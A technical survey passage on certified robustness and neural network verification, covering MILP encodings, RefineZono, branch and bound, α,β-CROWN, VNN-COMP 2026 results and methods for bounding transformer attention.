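De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tries to use adversarial training to recover some of the ordinary accuracy lost in certified training. He trains a teacher network with PGD, then trains a second network of the same architecture to be certifiable while keeping its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. To bound the distance between the two layers over the whole region, he computes an interval for each neuron in the second network's layer and uses the endpoint further from the teacher's value. He reports significantly better trade-offs between ordinary and certified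 accuracy, and the second network has far higher certified robustness than its teacher.

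## How present verifiers combine these methods

Networks trained with SABR and MTL-IBP reached their best certified accuracy only when researchers checked them with complete verifiers. A complete verifier searches through the cases in which neurons are on or off. Fast bounds reduce the number of cases by proving many neurons stable before the search begins and ruling out whole groups of cases during it. The search removes errors that no convex relaxation of single neurons can avoid.

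Integer programming shows why the bounds matter so much. For an unstable ReLU with input x, output y and bounds l and u, a verifier can add a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ x − l(1 − d).

These constraints force y = x when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. A linear program that includes both integer variables like d and continuous ones is called a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. Solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating d from the last two constraints then gives y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle relaxation. Tighter bounds l and u give the solver a tighter initial relaxation, and a neuron that the bounds prove stable needs no d.

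### RefineZono: tightening DeepZ's bounds

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono, which runs DeepZ but pauses after some affine layers to tighten the bounds on selected neurons. For each of these neurons, it minimises and maximises the value before the ReLU. It uses MILPs in the early layers, where they can give exact bounds, and linear programs with triangles in deeper layers, where MILPs take too long. DeepZ then continues with the new l and u, which give smaller parallelograms.

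Their example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [0, 1]. The first hidden layer computes a, the ReLU of x₁ + x₂, and b, the ReLU of x₁ − x₂. The second hidden layer computes p, the ReLU of a − b + 1, and q, the ReLU of a − b − 1. The output scores are 2p + q + 1.25 and p − q + 1.

DeepZ puts the input of q in [−1.5, 1], while a MILP finds the exact range, [−1, 1], which shrinks the parallelogram's area from 1.5 to 1. Linear programs for the last layer then show that the first score is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, so the first label always scores higher. DeepZ alone gives a lower bound of 1.65 for the first score and an upper bound of 3.6 for the second, which are too loose to prove this. This example also has an easier proof. The first score minus the second is p + 2q + 0.25, which is positive because ReLUs never return negative numbers.

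RefineZono skips neurons that are always off. It ranks the others by the width u − l of their range and again by the sum of the absolute values of their outgoing weights, then adds the two ranks. Neurons with a wide range and large outgoing weights come first. On the fully connected MNIST networks, the solver has one second for each problem in the top group and less for the rest. If it runs out of time, it still returns a valid but looser bound. When Singh and colleagues reversed the ranking on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono took about as long but certified two fewer images.

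The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier certified, with average times per image:

| Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 31% (0.6 s) | 47% (0.2 s) | 67% (194 s) |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 12% (3.7 s) | 30% (0.9 s) | 38% (826 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 7% (1.4 s) | 13% (6 s) | 21% (748 s) |
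| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) | 80% (193 s) |
| MNIST ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% (133 s) | 97% (400 s) | 97% (665 s) |
| CIFAR-10 6 × 100 | ordinary | 0.0012 | 31% (4 s) | 46% (0.6 s) | 46% (765 s) |

RefineZono more than doubled DeepZ's results on the first three networks, but it took minutes instead of seconds. It gained little on the networks trained with DiffAI, where DeepZ had already certified most images. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly's better fast bounds matched RefineZono's result in under a second, while RefineZono took twelve minutes. Singh and colleagues expected that refining DeepPoly's bounds instead of DeepZ's would improve the results further.

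RefineZono can also work as a complete verifier. It first runs DeepZ on the whole network and, if the proof fails, gives all the bounds to a MILP solver. On an MNIST network with 160 neurons at ε = 0.03, DeepZ alone certified fewer than 40% of the images, and the complete procedure certified 85%. Singh and colleagues also tried bounds from other methods, and the average time was 123 seconds with interval propagation, 35 with linear programs and 28 with DeepZ. Interval bounds are quick to compute but leave the solver more work, while bounds from linear programs take longer to compute.

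### Splitting one neuron at a time

Branch and bound interleaves the fast bound and the search:

1. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part of the problem is finished.
2. Otherwise, the verifier looks for a counterexample, for instance with an attack, and stops if it finds one.
3. If it finds none, it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off.
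4. It repeats these steps for each subproblem.

The property holds once the verifier has proved every subproblem. Unlike AI2, branch and bound never joins the two cases, so it avoids the errors from joining but may have to examine exponentially many subproblems.

The earlier example with output 2x₁ + 3x₂ − h has only one unstable neuron. Here h is the ReLU of x₁ − x₂, with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [4.5, 5]. Suppose we want to prove that the output always exceeds 21.4. The true minimum is 21.5, but DeepZ and the triangle relaxation both give a lower bound of 21.2. A split at x₁ − x₂ = 0 solves the problem:

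- If the neuron is off, its input lies in [−1, 0]. DeepZ's formulas give λ = 0 and μ = 0, so h = 0. The output is 2x₁ + 3x₂, which is at least 21.5.
- If the neuron is on, its input lies in [0, 1.5]. The formulas give λ = 1 and μ = 0, so h = x₁ − x₂. The output is x₁ + 4x₂, which is at least 22.

The triangle also becomes a line in each case. Both relaxations are now exact at the neuron, and the smaller of the two bounds, 21.5, is the true minimum.

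The upper bound in the "off" case takes one more step. Over the original box, 2x₁ + 3x₂ can reach 27, at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, but the verifier should exclude this point because the neuron is on there. With the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂, the true maximum is 25. A linear programming solver would find this value, but a search may need thousands of such bounds, and calling a solver for each would take too long.

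### How α,β-CROWN avoids the solver

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe α,β-CROWN as combining backward linear bounds with branch and bound, both running on a GPU. α and β are two sets of numbers that the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds.

Each α is the slope of the lower line at an unstable ReLU, a slope that DeepZ holds fixed. In the example, the upper bound on the output before the split was 27 − α, so gradient steps raise α to its limit of 1, where the bound is exact. The verifier can stop adjusting α at any time because every intermediate bound is also valid.

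α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes that it uses to bound the hidden neurons. This tightens l and u themselves, so the result can be better than that of a linear program that keeps the original l and u.

Each β is a multiplier for a split constraint, like the multipliers in the dual of a linear program. In the "off" case, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, so subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) cannot lower the output for any β ≥ 0. This gives

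2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ (2 − β)x₁ + (3 + β)x₂.

For β between 0 and 2, the right-hand side is at most 6(2 − β) + 5(3 + β) = 27 − β over the box. The best choice, β = 2, gives the true maximum of 25. Larger values loosen the bound but keep it valid. The verifier can therefore adjust α and β together by following gradients, and it can process many subproblems at once.

Verifiers can also strengthen the search with cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that remove part of a relaxation without removing any counterexample, and which can link several neurons. For activation functions without on and off cases, such as the sigmoid, they can strengthen it by dividing a neuron's input range into shorter intervals, where straight lines fit the curve better. α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP solver on some smaller networks and supplies it with bounds from its own analysis, much as RefineZono uses bounds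 from DeepZ.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, 16 of them in the regular track. In 2026, eleven teams entered, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one, with no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

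The networks range from tiny controllers to VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The time limit per problem is 20 seconds for a set of small text classifiers, 100 seconds for image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 20 minutes on average for VGG-16.

The table shows selected results from the regular track. "Penalised" counts wrong answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples.

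| Tool | Main approach | Rank | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several bounds, branch and bound | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
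| NNV | star sets | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 6 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| nnenum | star sets | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. It also proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, but these include changes to a single pixel as well as changes to the whole image, so the network's size exaggerates their difficulty. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came a close second without a penalty.

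Another entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples with an attack and then tries CROWN bounds with and without optimised slopes. It never splits a neuron, so it helps to show how much the search contributes.

| Benchmark | Problems | SuperSimple, proofs | α,β-CROWN, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Text classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
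| Networks with added unstable neurons | 120 | 28 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 0 | 127 |

Bounds alone were almost enough on the malware classifiers. On the others, α,β-CROWN proved at least two and a half times as many properties as bounds alone did. The CIFAR-100 row overstates the difference because the benchmark's designers had removed images that plain CROWN could certify.

Some certifiably trained networks remain difficult to verify. One benchmark uses 60 properties of such networks and deliberately includes some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and PyRAT settled 16. In the tests used to build the benchmark, at ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images on a seven-layer network and timed out on 6.58%. On a wider version of the network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%.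 The first network could therefore be robust on up to 72.62% of the images and the wider one on up to 74.61%, so the certificates can't show which is more robust.

### What the verdicts prove

The competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Tools can therefore earn points for answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples the inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as unsound, yet it received full points for 115 of them on the aircraft networks.

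The penalty totals are also hard to interpret because they do not show how many penalties were for false proofs. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The text classifiers accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58.

α,β-CROWN's only penalty came on a benchmark that hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks rarely find them. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually, which would settle more of these questions.

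### Where zonotopes and linear programs remain

Among the leading tools, PyRAT and CORA are the most similar to AI2 and DeepZ. CORA propagates batches of zonotopes on a GPU, splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly narrows the region that could contain a violation. It settled 184 of the 186 aircraft problems but none of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. PyRAT settled all of the aircraft problems and 119 of the CIFAR-100 problems. Its developers say that it accounts for rounding errors on CPUs, but in the competition it ran on a machine with a GPU, so that guarantee may not cover all of its results.

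*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes zonotopes whose noise symbols must also satisfy linear constraints. When the verifier splits a ReLU, it can record the on or off condition as one of these constraints, which avoids the loss of precision in AI2's meets. To find a neuron's range, PyRAT introduces a multiplier for each constraint. In the "off" case above, this is the same calculation as the one with β in backward linear bounds.

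NNV and nnenum use star sets, which also restrict the variables of an affine expression with linear constraints. Both tools can split these sets exactly at a ReLU, and nnenum analyses them with linear programs. NeuralSAT is closer to Planet because it combines a clause-learning, SAT-style search with network bounds and a linear programming solver. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, which still uses a benchmark from Marabou's developers.

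### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound because of a step called attention. Attention computes a score for each pair of input parts, such as words or image patches, by taking the inner product of two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights eˢⁱ/(eˢ¹ + … + eˢⁿ) that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average a third set of vectors.

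The inner products are already hard to bound because both vectors depend on the input. For two numbers x and y in [0, 1], the product satisfies xy ≥ 0 and xy ≥ x + y − 1. Any weighted average of these two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so a verifier can adjust the weighting much as it adjusts α for a ReLU. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes two families of adjustable linear bounds for these inner products.

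*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) showed with the verifier DeepT that zonotopes can also handle attention. However, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) argue in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes cannot represent softmax precisely. They add linear constraints and symbols that take only two values, so that one shape can describe a nonconvex set. Earlier versions needed a MILP solver to find such a shape's range, but Winninger and colleagues use duality to avoid this.

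*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact minimum of a softmax average when each score ranges over an interval. The average is w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ, where the wᵢ are the softmax weights and the cᵢ are fixed. Raising one score moves the average towards its cᵢ but never past it, so the average only rises or only falls as that score increases. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at an end of its interval, the upper end for small cᵢ and the lower end for large cᵢ. After sorting the cᵢ, the verifier only has to find where to switch from upper to lower ends, which leaves about n candidates instead of 2ⁿ.

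This is the tightest bound that the intervals alone allow, but the intervals don't capture how the scores depend on one another. The method improved certification rates on attention models for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The competition's vision transformer benchmark shows how far certification now reaches. It has two networks with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The perturbation is ε = 1/255, one brightness level, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The 200 CIFAR-10 images are difficult cases because the designers removed those that a simple CROWN-like method could certify and those on which an attack succeeded. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of them, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

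A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark, with the known counterexamples removed, is unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Some image generators in the competition also contain transformers. The generator networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and Ladner and colleagues don't give separate sizes for the transformer versions.

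For language models, the perturbation region usually contains changes to word vectors. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest ε that a verifier can certify, and notes that the certificate also covers synonym substitutions within the region.

Verifiers do not yet scale to whole language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) therefore applied verification to GPT-2, which is much larger than the certified vision transformers, one layer at a time. They bounded the difference between parts of GPT-2 and simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. They built each layer's region from a set of altered inputs instead of propagating one region through all the earlier layers, so their bounds are not robustness certificates for GPT-2's predictions.

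Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard programs for computing linear bounds must fit all their weights and coefficients on a single GPU. They adapt two techniques from large-scale training to divide this data among several GPUs, which makes room for larger networks but doesn't tighten the relaxations.
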